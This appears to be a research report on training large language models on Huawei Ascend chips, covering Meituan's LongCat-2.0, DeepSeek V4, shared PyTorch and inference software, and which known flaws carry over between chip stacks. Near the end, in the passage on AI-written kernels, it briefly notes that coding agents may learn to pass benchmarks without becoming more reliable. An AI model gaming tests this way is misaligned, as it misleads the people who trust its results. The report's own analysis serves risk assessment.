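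Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, also found Meituan's account technically feasible and estimated that the training took 1.7 million accelerator-days. But nobody outside the company has confirmed the account, and Meituan has not published the exact duration or how often machines failed. The claim also covers only the full training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, so Meituan could have done some earlier experiments on Nvidia chips.

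The resulting model is competent but not among the best. In Meituan's own comparison, it solved 59.5 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 58.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that it scored close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in outside tests.

### Which chip Meituan used

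The chips were probably Huawei's. Meituan's blog mentions HCCL, Huawei's communication library, and TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* also reports that LongCat-2.0 used it. The chips' generation is harder to establish.

Cunningham argues that Meituan probably did not use the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB, while the 910C has 128 GB. Cunningham thinks Meituan more likely used the older 910B, which has 64 GB, or a similar chip from another company.

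This argument depends on what counts as one chip. The 910C is a package containing two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each with its own memory. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming these chips, and *SMC-AI* (2026) both give 64 GB per die, and *SMC-AI* gives a total of 128 GB per package. Engineers often treat each die as a separate device. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training with the 910C by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, puts the memory of "each Ascend 910C NPU" at 64 GB. If Meituan counted the same way, its statement about memory would be true of the 910C too. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, lists 64 GB per die among the reasons people in the field suspect Meituan used the 910C.

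The layout of the cluster is a slightly better clue, and it makes the 910C somewhat more likely. Meituan grouped its machines into "superpods" of up to 48. If each machine held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, a full superpod had 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs.

Meituan's 50,000 chips could be 25,000 packages if it counted each die as a chip. xyzlabs notes that some reports put the number as high as 60,000, and that both the count and the chip model are partly inferred.

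Either generation would have changed which numerical errors Meituan had to guard against. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists bf16, but not FP8, among the formats the Ascend 910 supports. A developer using these chips therefore avoids the imprecise FP8 sums of Nvidia's Hopper chips, but could still encounter the biased bf16 rounding in FlashAttention, which Qiu and Yao reproduced on the Ascend 910B.

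### Rollbacks and bit errors

According to the model card, pre-training finished with no rollbacks (returns to an earlier saved state after something goes wrong) and no unrecovered jumps in the loss. Completing such a long run without a rollback would reflect well on the hardware and Meituan's engineers, though small errors may have gone unnoticed.

Meituan says it used deterministic operations, which give exactly the same result for the same input. Ordinary training software often does not, because chips add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. In the bf16 number format, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice leaves the total at 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Meituan's software keeps the order the same by adding numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on.

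With deterministic computation, healthy machines get exactly the same result from the same calculation, so it is easier to find silent data corruption by repeating calculations on a second machine. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on Meituan's previous model, gives this as one reason for using deterministic computation. For LongCat-2.0, Meituan also used software to look for flipped bits.

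Meituan's safeguards deal mainly with faults that occur independently from chip to chip, because a second chip of the same type would not expose an error in a shared kernel or chip design.

Determinism can also slow training. Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* reports that deterministic versions of some operations were at first 20 to 70 times slower on Chinese chips, and that Meituan cut the performance loss to about 5 percent for the attention gradient by rewriting the kernel. The article is not very reliable, however. It gives the cluster size as 5 to 6 million cards, probably a mistranslation of 50,000 to 60,000.

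### Earlier and smaller runs

These are the main cases in which developers trained, or tried to train, models on Chinese chips:

| Model | Who did the work | Stage | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | Pre-training | More than 8,000 Ascend |
| Index-1.9B | Bilibili | Pre-training | 128 Ascend 910B |
| DeepSeek R2 | DeepSeek, with Huawei's help | Training, abandoned | Ascend |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu | Full training, according to Zhipu | Ascend |
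| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Full training and inference | About 50,000, maker not named |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Inference; role in training disputed | Ascend |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, adapted | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and Huawei | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C |

Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model to complete full training on Chinese-made chips. This is right by total number of weights, but Huawei had already trained a model with about as much computation. *Import AI 409* (Clark, April 2025) described that model, Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on more than 8,000 Ascend chips. It has 135 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. Huawei's paper on it reports 13.2 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than for LongCat-2.0.

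Meituan did a training run of this size as a customer. Huawei, by contrast, can design a model around its own chips, and its engineers can repair the underlying software when it breaks. A mixture of experts is also harder to train across many machines, because the chips must keep sending tokens to whichever machine holds the right expert. Huawei has trained a mixture of experts too, a later Pangu model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In that run, the model's own calculations used about 30 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, a measure called model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

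DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, Epoch AI reports. It went back to Nvidia. The failure became public in August 2025, four months after Huawei's success with Pangu Ultra, so the chips could support long runs by then. The problem may have been the software or the difficulty of moving methods DeepSeek had developed on Nvidia's chips to Ascend, but neither company has explained it in detail.

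In January 2026 the Beijing developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained from start to finish on Ascend. The model is far smaller than LongCat-2.0, so it is weak evidence about training frontier models, but it does show that another customer could use the chips for training, not just inference.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Ascend. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but it remained unclear which stage. TechRadar, however, says DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to run V4-Pro, the larger version. Machine Heart says DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Chinese chips, but it also misdates the preview by two months.

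In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in private for about four hours, and an apparent transcript later spread online. In it, Liang says DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its fundraising and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the meeting took place, but some of the transcript's numbers may still be wrong.

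Even if the number is correct, it does not show where DeepSeek pre-trained V4. The fleet was not obviously too small. V4-Pro is about the same size as LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights and 49 billion active, and if it also needed two million accelerator-days, 16,000 similar chips could have done the work in 125 days. The timing is a bigger problem. The transcript refers to Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series, and according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, the first chip in that series entered mass production in March 2026. DeepSeek released the preview only weeks later, so chips from that series can hardly have done much of the pre-training, although DeepSeek may also have had older Ascend chips.

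The chips are more likely to be used for inference. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running mostly V4-Flash, the smaller version, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, while paying customers use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion. The spare capacity would be enough for much of the post-training, since most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating possible answers, which needs similar hardware to inference.

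Others have since post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei used at least 1,000 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how the team started with DeepSeek's finished weights and trained the model further on operations research problems, such as planning deliveries, which raised its average score from 70.2 to 77.3 percent.

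At first, the chips used only 11.7 percent of their peak arithmetic capacity to train the model. In early measurements, communication took up about half of their working time, and the most time-consuming kernel, which computes gradients for the model's attention, left the arithmetic units mostly idle while it moved data. After the team divided the work differently and rewrote kernels, utilization reached 34.2 percent. This post-training updated every weight, as pre-training does, so it tested many of the same operations. But it was a much easier test of reliability, because the cluster was small and the model had already acquired most of its knowledge.

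Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips but choose Nvidia's when they can get them. A serious flaw in CUDA or in an Nvidia chip could therefore affect the pre-training of some leading Chinese models, even those that later run on Ascend.

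### Speed compared with Nvidia

The gap between the two companies' chips is much wider for training than for inference. Cunningham compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, with Nvidia's GB300:

| Measure | GB300's advantage over the 950DT |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 times |
| Raw arithmetic | About 5 times |
| Inference | About 3 times |
| Large-scale training | 8 to 10 times |

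The last two rows come from a model of how the systems would perform, not from measurements.

The gap is smaller for inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, because Nvidia's advantage in memory bandwidth is only about twofold. To write one token, LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion weights, or 48 GB in an 8-bit format. The 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second, so reading those weights once takes 12 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. In practice, a system spreads the model over many chips and serves many users each time it reads the weights, but memory often remains the bottleneck.

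Training does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it reads, so Nvidia's lead in raw speed matters more here. Hardware failures and communication between chips widen the gap further. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which probably took about twice as much computation as LongCat-2.0. The estimate ranges from 33 to 146 days, depending on how well the cluster works. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

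Huawei is more competitive on cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Cunningham also estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300. A company that mostly runs finished models could therefore switch from Nvidia at a modest cost, while one that trains them would pay much more.

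### China's share of computing power

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure includes the Nvidia and AMD chips they had bought. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

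Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. That is about 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

DIGITIMES's forecast sounds much higher. It expects Chinese designers to ship 2.12 million advanced accelerators in 2026 and hold about 13 percent of the world market. The percentage seems to be a share of chips, not computing power, and most of the Chinese chips are considerably slower than Nvidia's.

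The supply of HBM is the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year would have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would be the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that is easier to get.

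Domestic chips made under these conditions can still share suppliers with Nvidia's. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. If Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on such chips, it avoided CUDA and Nvidia's driver but still depended on companies that make the memory in Nvidia's accelerators. A practical Rowhammer attack on one of those companies' HBM might therefore work on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Huawei will lose this overlap as it moves to Chinese memory, but newer and less tested memory could have its own weaknesses.

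### Huawei's position inside China

Before American export controls, Nvidia claimed 95 percent of China's market. It now has about 55 percent of the market for AI servers, and Chinese suppliers have 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. DIGITIMES attributes the shift to Chinese policy, the growth of cloud data centers and unreliable supplies from the United States. Pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 also contributed.

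Huawei has gained the most. DIGITIMES expects it to take more than half of the domestic market in 2026, well ahead of Cambricon, Hygon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue at about $12 billion, at least 60 percent more than the year before.

One measure of shared exposure is the probability that two randomly chosen servers in China have chips from the same supplier. When Nvidia had 95 percent of the market, this was about 90 percent (0.95²). At a 55 percent share, Nvidia contributes only 30 percent (0.55²), and the Chinese suppliers could add at most another 17 percentage points, if they were all one company. So far, policy has made the Chinese market more varied. If Nvidia left and Huawei took 80 percent, the probability would rise to at least 64 percent. That could still be below the earlier 90 percent, but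 most servers would again depend on a single company's chips.

Large-scale pre-training is already more concentrated than the market as a whole. Pangu Ultra and GLM-Image depended on Ascend, and LongCat-2.0 probably did too. Different companies' chips use different software, number formats and ways of communicating, so a developer cannot easily combine them in one training run and needs tens of thousands of the same kind. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham, so it could in principle supply a cluster as large as Meituan's, but only by committing about a third of a year's output to one customer. Biren, another Chinese designer, has disclosed just over 10,000 chips in use. Smaller designers are better placed to win inference work, where a developer can divide users among several kinds of chip. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX said their chips could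 run LongCat-2.0 as soon as Meituan released the weights.

The smaller designers may share Huawei's supply problems. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete with Huawei for memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as the smaller designers expand. Buyers would have more chip designers to choose from, but a fault or stoppage at CXMT could affect nearly all of them.

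## What Huawei's software shares with PyTorch and CUDA

A developer who moves from Nvidia to Ascend replaces the chip, the driver and CUDA, but can keep much of the software above them, along with any flaws in it.

### One Ascend training system, layer by layer

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's team post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei's 910C chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* describes the software it used in unusual detail:

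| Layer | What the team used | Shared with Nvidia users? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | Yes |
| Method of dividing the model among chips | Methods from Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Yes |
| Training library | MindSpeed-LLM and TorchTitan-NPU | Partly |
| Portable kernels | Triton, with Huawei's compiler | The language, but not all of the compiler |
| Chip-specific kernels | Ascend C and CANN libraries | No |
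| Communication library | HCCL | No |
| Driver and chip | Ascend | No |

TorchTitan-NPU adapts a training library from the PyTorch project. MindSpeed-LLM is Huawei's own library for training language models. Huawei has instructed users installing it to download Megatron-LM from Nvidia's repository and copy its main folder into MindSpeed-LLM, so some of Nvidia's code can run on Huawei's chips.

The team also took parallel folding from Megatron-LM. This method reduces communication by letting developers split the attention layers among chips in one way and the experts in another. A mistake in the method, such as counting some gradients twice, could appear in both companies' versions. A bug in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, would not affect Huawei's chips because Huawei's library, HCCL, is separate code.

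The team's profile of one training step shows where Ascend needs different software. The measured chips ran 206,503 kernels, excluding communication. Of these, 58 percent finished in less than 20 microseconds, and together they took up only 2.2 percent of the kernels' total running time. There were so many short kernels because PyTorch normally runs each small operation as soon as the program reaches it. For example, the gradient of one activation function (a formula that a model applies to each number) ran as a long chain of comparisons, conversions and copies. The team replaced this chain with a single kernel written in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language, and cut the time from 805 to 246 milliseconds.

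Triton kernels ran correctly on Ascend but often slowly. An Ascend chip has separate units for matrix operations and simpler arithmetic, and a fast kernel must closely control how data moves between these units and the chip's small internal memories. Triton hides most of this from the programmer. For one normalization step, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, the Triton kernel took 2,307 microseconds and an Ascend C version took 309.

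In these rewrites the team kept the mathematical formulas and changed how the chip computes them. A bug in how a CUDA kernel handles memory would therefore not carry over, but a mistake in a formula probably would. The team checked its new activation kernel against the gradient that PyTorch calculates automatically, so the check would have missed an error that both shared.

Rounding is partly shared. In one part of the model, the original PyTorch code converted numbers from bf16 to 32 bits early. The team moved this conversion inside the chip, which cut the time that part spent on separate conversions from 413 to 14 milliseconds per step, and kept 32-bit precision for the sums that needed it. But the same model can now round at different points on Ascend and Nvidia chips, which may avoid an old error or introduce a new one.

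### How PyTorch runs on Ascend

Huawei connects PyTorch to CANN with a plug-in, torch_npu. When a program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch's dispatcher looks up the version of that operation for the chip that holds the data. PyTorch reserves a slot named PrivateUse1 for chips whose supporting code is kept outside the main project, and torch_npu uses it to register Ascend's versions of the operations.

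The installation guide in Ascend for PyTorch's *TorchNPU* tells users to install the ordinary CPU build of PyTorch first and then add the plug-in. Huawei's users therefore get all the PyTorch code that does not depend on the chip, including the code that loads files and computes gradients, from the same project that Nvidia's users rely on.

Developers may hardly need to change their programs to run them on Ascend. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained and ran entirely on Ascend. Their software redirects PyTorch's CUDA commands to the Ascend chip, so the word "cuda" can stay in the model's files. A search for mentions of CUDA, like that of Ríos and colleagues, could therefore wrongly count such a model as trained on Nvidia's chips. The kernels that carry out the commands are different, though. The developers used Huawei's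 attention kernel. The GPU version of the mixture-of-experts code used Triton, so they rebuilt that code on another Huawei kernel.

Ascend users also share the risk of poisoned packages. *PanguMotion* (2026), a system for predicting how road traffic will move, ran on Ascend through PyTorch Lightning, the library that attackers poisoned in April 2026. The malware stole credentials from the host computer and did not need an Nvidia chip. The torch_npu plug-in is also on PyPI, and version 2.14.0 has no provenance metadata, a record that helps users check where a package came from. Recent versions of PyTorch load the plug-in automatically, so a malicious release could run as soon as a program imported PyTorch.

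Updates are more complicated than on a machine with only PyTorch, because torch_npu, PyTorch, CANN and the driver all have to be compatible. If a new version of PyTorch fixes a security flaw, an Ascend user may have to wait for Huawei to release a matching version of the torch_npu plug-in.

Huawei also helps govern PyTorch. In October 2023 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the project, and received a seat on the governing board (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon also joined at the top membership level in September 2026 (The Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026). More than 250 Chinese organizations contribute to the foundation's projects, which include vLLM and Safetensors.

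Huawei wants native Ascend support to be developed and released within the main PyTorch project. That could shorten the wait for fixes and catch more Ascend bugs before release, but it would also tie Ascend more closely to PyTorch.

Depending on PyTorch is different from depending on Nvidia, however, because PyTorch's licence lets anyone copy and change the code. If Chinese developers lost access to the foundation, they could keep using the copies they already have, but they would lose the shared maintenance and have to fix new flaws themselves. A flaw in PyTorch is still a danger to all the developers who share it.

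### MindSpore and PaddlePaddle

MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, is a more complete alternative. It has its own code for building models and calculating gradients, so a developer who uses it on Ascend avoids both PyTorch and CUDA. *AcOrch* (2026), a paper on training another kind of neural network, cites benchmarks in which Ascend ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch.

Huawei used MindSpore to train its 200-billion-weight PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips in 2021, and Zhipu said it used MindSpore to train its image generator, GLM-Image. But Huawei does not use MindSpore for everything. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes how the company's cloud service runs models with TorchAir, which Huawei built on its PyTorch plug-in.

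The number of MindSpore users is hard to estimate. Huawei reported 4 million Ascend developers in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), but that figure does not separate MindSpore users from PyTorch users. Among recent large Ascend projects whose software is documented, several use PyTorch, so MindSpore probably gives the Chinese industry less diversity than its technical independence would allow.

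A lab that ran PyTorch on one Ascend cluster and MindSpore on another would still depend on CANN for both. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* explains that CANN's graph engine compiles models from both frameworks. An error in the graph engine, the kernels or the driver could affect both clusters.

Baidu also has a separate framework, PaddlePaddle, which it used to train its ERNIE 4.5 models. It trained them on Nvidia GPUs, so it still depended on CUDA, though not on PyTorch. Baidu published versions of the weights for PyTorch too, presumably because more outside developers use it. Hugging Face reports that Baidu continued pre-training a vision and language model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips.

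Separately written frameworks can contain similar mistakes. The model-loading function in Baidu's PaddlePaddle uses pickle, the Python format that made PyTorch's `torch.load` dangerous. PaddlePaddle versions before 2.4 also had an audio function that ran user-supplied text as Python code. Baidu's programmers could make these mistakes without copying PyTorch because they are easy to make in Python.

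### Inference engines on Ascend

Developers also use shared code when they run their finished models. The vLLM project has a plug-in for Ascend, vLLM-Ascend, which replaces much of the original engine, including the attention kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the plug-in as a young, fast-changing reimplementation that covers only some of the features available with CUDA.

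The unsafe code that Oligo Security found in vLLM handled messages between servers and did not depend on the chip. Ascend users running the old vLLM engine could therefore have had the same flaw, unless the plug-in replaced that code. MindSpore users could also have had it, because MindSpore's developers have made a vLLM plug-in too.

Meituan recommends running LongCat-2.0 with SGLang on GPUs and with SGLang-FluentLLM on Chinese accelerators. The name SGLang-FluentLLM suggests that it is a version of SGLang. If so, it may share some of SGLang's flaws, and Meituan would have to add each SGLang fix to it.

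### Opening CANN's source code

CANN used to be closed to outsiders, like much of CUDA. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open the code. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set (a layer between the compiler and the chip), however, rotating chairman Eric Xu said Huawei would open only the interfaces, according to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025).

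Huawei first published driver code in December 2025. CANN's *driver* (2025) lists three main parts: an interface for managing the cards, a layer that hides hardware differences from other software, and a driver development kit. It does not list the chip's firmware. Nvidia also publishes part of its driver and keeps its firmware closed, so a country that distrusts closed firmware would have similar reasons to worry about both companies.

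Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reports that in August 2026 Huawei also open-sourced AscendNPU IR, the basis of its Ascend compiler. An intermediate representation (IR) is a form that a program takes between the programmer's code and the chip's instructions. Huawei built this one with MLIR, a compiler toolkit that began at Google and that Triton also uses. A bug in MLIR could in principle affect several kinds of chip, but most errors in the last steps, which produce the instructions for a particular chip, would affect only that kind.

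Opening the code lets outside researchers find flaws, but it also helps attackers look for them. Nvidia published its open driver modules in 2022, so outsiders have had much longer to examine them than to examine Huawei's. Published research on flaws in CANN and the Ascend driver is hard to find, though this may be more because few people have looked than because the code is good. The public catalogue of software flaws lists several in MindSpore from 2021. Some could cause an operation to read memory outside its bounds when given data of an unexpected shape.

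The Ascend driver has the same kind of privileges as Nvidia's. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for protecting models from an untrusted cloud provider, describes the driver as a set of modules that run inside the Linux operating-system kernel. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the driver might also be able to escape a container. The attacker would need a different flaw from the one in Gwangju, unless the flaw was in Linux itself, which both companies' servers use.

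### Foreign parts in Ascend chips

Some of the hardware is also shared. The Canadian firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean parts in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory.

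ETH Zurich researchers produced Rowhammer errors in HBM2, an earlier type of memory closely related to the 910C's. Their results may be more relevant to the 910C than to Nvidia's newest GPUs, which use later generations of HBM. Nobody has published a practical Rowhammer attack on an Ascend chip, and Huawei's memory controller may have defences that the test board lacked.

A shared manufacturer matters more for production defects and supply than for design errors, because Huawei designed the processor itself. American pressure on TSMC or the Korean memory makers can reduce the number of new Ascend chips but cannot switch off the ones Huawei has already sold.

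### Which earlier flaws would carry over

This table applies the earlier cases to two setups, PyTorch on Ascend and MindSpore on Ascend. Only the FlashAttention result in the PyTorch column comes from a test on an Ascend chip. The other entries are inferences from which code and parts each setup uses.

| Flaw | PyTorch on Ascend | MindSpore on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driver and Container Toolkit | No (inference) | No (inference) |
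| Rowhammer | Possible, if an attack works on the same HBM (inference) | Same (inference) |
| `torch.load` | Yes, in affected PyTorch versions (inference) | No, for MindSpore's own files (inference) |
| Unsafe messages in vLLM and SGLang | Yes, if the engine kept the code (inference) | Only with an engine that has the code (inference) |
| Gradient accumulation | Yes, with the faulty training libraries (inference) | Not through those libraries, but possible as a separate mistake (inference) |
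| FlashAttention rounding | Yes, on the Ascend 910B (tested) | Probably, with a similar kernel (inference) |
| Hopper's FP8 sums | No (inference) | No (inference) |

MindSpore avoids the `torch.load` flaw because its usual format for saved weights does not use pickle. But a MindSpore developer who downloads a model in PyTorch's format may still have to open it with PyTorch to convert it, and would then lose that protection.

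The gradient accumulation error in Hugging Face's Transformers library would not have reached MindSpore's users, but a team writing its own training loop could easily make the same mistake.

Qiu and Yao's test on Ascend suggests that the chip and the framework matter less than the method for FlashAttention. MindSpore and PyTorch can both call attention kernels from CANN, so changing the framework might not change the calculation at all.

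Huawei's 910 series does not support FP8, so it avoids Hopper's FP8 problem. The newer 950 series does support FP8 and needs to be tested separately for the problem. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek designed one FP8 format with the next generation of Chinese chips in mind, but chips that use the same number format do not necessarily have the same error.

### Younger code with fewer testers

Leaving Nvidia also means giving up software that very many people have tested. Yu ran two demanding models on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips and had to apply twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend to get them working properly. Under sustained load, kernels sometimes accessed out-of-range memory addresses, which crashed the service. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

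Another of the faults produced wrong answers without a crash or any warning. The model, which could read both text and images, passed several parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer. Yu had split it into two stages on different groups of chips. Between the stages, the plug-in merged the streams into one, then copied the result to restore the original number of streams. This made the streams identical, so the model's output was wrong.

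This fault appeared only when someone split the model into stages, and the standard setup for text models used a single stage. Several of the other faults also needed an unusual combination of features. An engine with six features that can each be on or off has 64 combinations to test. CUDA's many users try a large share of such combinations in their ordinary work, while a smaller community leaves more untested.

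Yu's second model was a judge that scored answers from twenty language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions about values and safety. It did not use the split into stages that caused the silent error, but a fault in such a judge could distort all twenty models' safety scores at once, even if their developers used different chips.

Yu's results probably make Ascend look worse than it is for most users. The study covers one machine and one series of engine versions, and Yu chose both models from the hardest kinds to run. Later versions may have fixed some of the faults. After the patches, the image-reading model scored at least as well as a reference version, so the chips could do the work correctly.

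Yu recommends finding silent errors by comparing each layer's results with those of a trusted version on CUDA or a CPU. CPUs are slow, so a Chinese lab has a reason to keep a few Nvidia machines for these checks even after moving its main work to Ascend.

### Kernels written by AI

AI can do much of the work of adapting software to Ascend, as it did when Anthropic tried AMD's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* introduces AuraKernel, an AI agent that improves kernels for Ascend. The agent changes the code, compiles it, checks the results and measures the speed on a real chip. It keeps a new version only if the version is at least 2 percent faster and passes the accuracy test, which the agent cannot edit. AuraKernel made the gradient kernel for the model's attention up to 1.24 times as fast, and 14 Triton kernels about twice as fast on average.

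The same thing is happening with other chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that the startup Infinity's agents rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours, according to Infinity's founder, Jeremy Nixon. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software for several kinds of chip, thinks the excitement is "very overblown" because writing code is a small part of the work. Bing Xu, who sold a chip software startup to Nvidia, considers verification the biggest bottleneck.

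Accuracy tests can miss the kind of error that spreads between chips. The rounding error in Qiu and Yao's FlashAttention example was about 0.3 percent. PyTorch's standard tolerance for comparing bf16 results is 1.6 percent, so a kernel with this error would pass. Such small errors caused harm because many of them occurred in the same direction.

A better test would look at the average error over many results. Suppose a kernel has random errors of about 0.3 percent and a bias of 0.03 percent. In a single result the bias is invisible. Averaged over 10,000 independent results, the random part shrinks to about

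0.3 / √10,000 = 0.003 percent

and the bias is ten times as large. The test would need numbers from real training runs, because the FlashAttention bias depended on patterns that random inputs might not contain.

If developers use the same AI model to write kernels for Nvidia, Ascend and Trainium, the model may introduce the same mistake on all three. Each chip has its own language, so the kernels would look different, but the model could still use the same unsafe formula or omit the same special case in each. Models have also been trained on far more public CUDA code than Ascend C, so they may reproduce CUDA patterns in Ascend kernels. None of these sources documents a shared error that started this way.

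*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark with a contact author at Huawei, points out that the field lacked a shared, independent scale for judging AI-written CANN kernels. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) tests coding agents on more than 400 tasks from real CANN projects. Such benchmarks can reveal common weaknesses in AI-written code, but agents trained on the same tests may learn to pass them without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

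Portable kernels raise a similar problem without AI. DeepSeek wrote some kernels for its V3.2 model in TileLang, a language meant to work on several companies' chips. Writing a kernel once saves effort and lets everyone benefit from a fix, but a mistake in its formula affects every chip that runs it.

### Real or partial diversification

The best argument that Ascend provides real diversification is that it replaces the layers where a failure could do the most damage. Its users do not run Nvidia's driver, which controls the whole machine, or Nvidia's firmware, where a remote off switch would most likely be. Many ordinary CUDA bugs cannot affect them either, because Huawei has its own compiler, communication library and main kernels. Developers can also avoid PyTorch by choosing MindSpore.

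Huawei's chips may provide only partial diversification, because many developers who use them keep PyTorch and inference engines based on vLLM or SGLang, and some use training methods and code from Nvidia. Errors in formulas can carry over from one chip to another even when engineers rewrite every kernel. Huawei is also working to integrate Ascend further into PyTorch, and AI-written and portable kernels may make the lower layers more alike.

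Much depends on how serious flaws divide between the shared software and the software for each chip. Suppose a developer on Nvidia's stack has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. In the first case, 0.2 percentage points come from software that Ascend users share, and 0.8 points from Nvidia's own layers. Suppose also that Huawei's layers, being younger, fail three times as often as Nvidia's, or 2.4 percent of the time. If the failures in the separate layers are independent, the chance that a developer on Nvidia and one on Ascend both fail is about

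0.002 + 0.008 × 0.024 ≈ 0.0022

compared with 0.01 if both used Nvidia and any flaw hit both. Joint failures become more than four times rarer, even though the developer on Ascend now has a 2.6 percent chance of failing instead of 1 percent.

In the second case, 0.8 percentage points come from the shared software and 0.2 from Nvidia's layers, so the chance of a joint failure falls only from 0.01 to about 0.008. Making Huawei's layers as reliable as Nvidia's would help Huawei's customers but would barely change that chance.

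Nobody has measured this division, and it probably depends on the kind of failure. Ascend protects almost completely against a forced shutdown by Nvidia or the American government, because almost all of that risk lies in the chip, driver and firmware, but it gives almost no protection against malicious Python packages.
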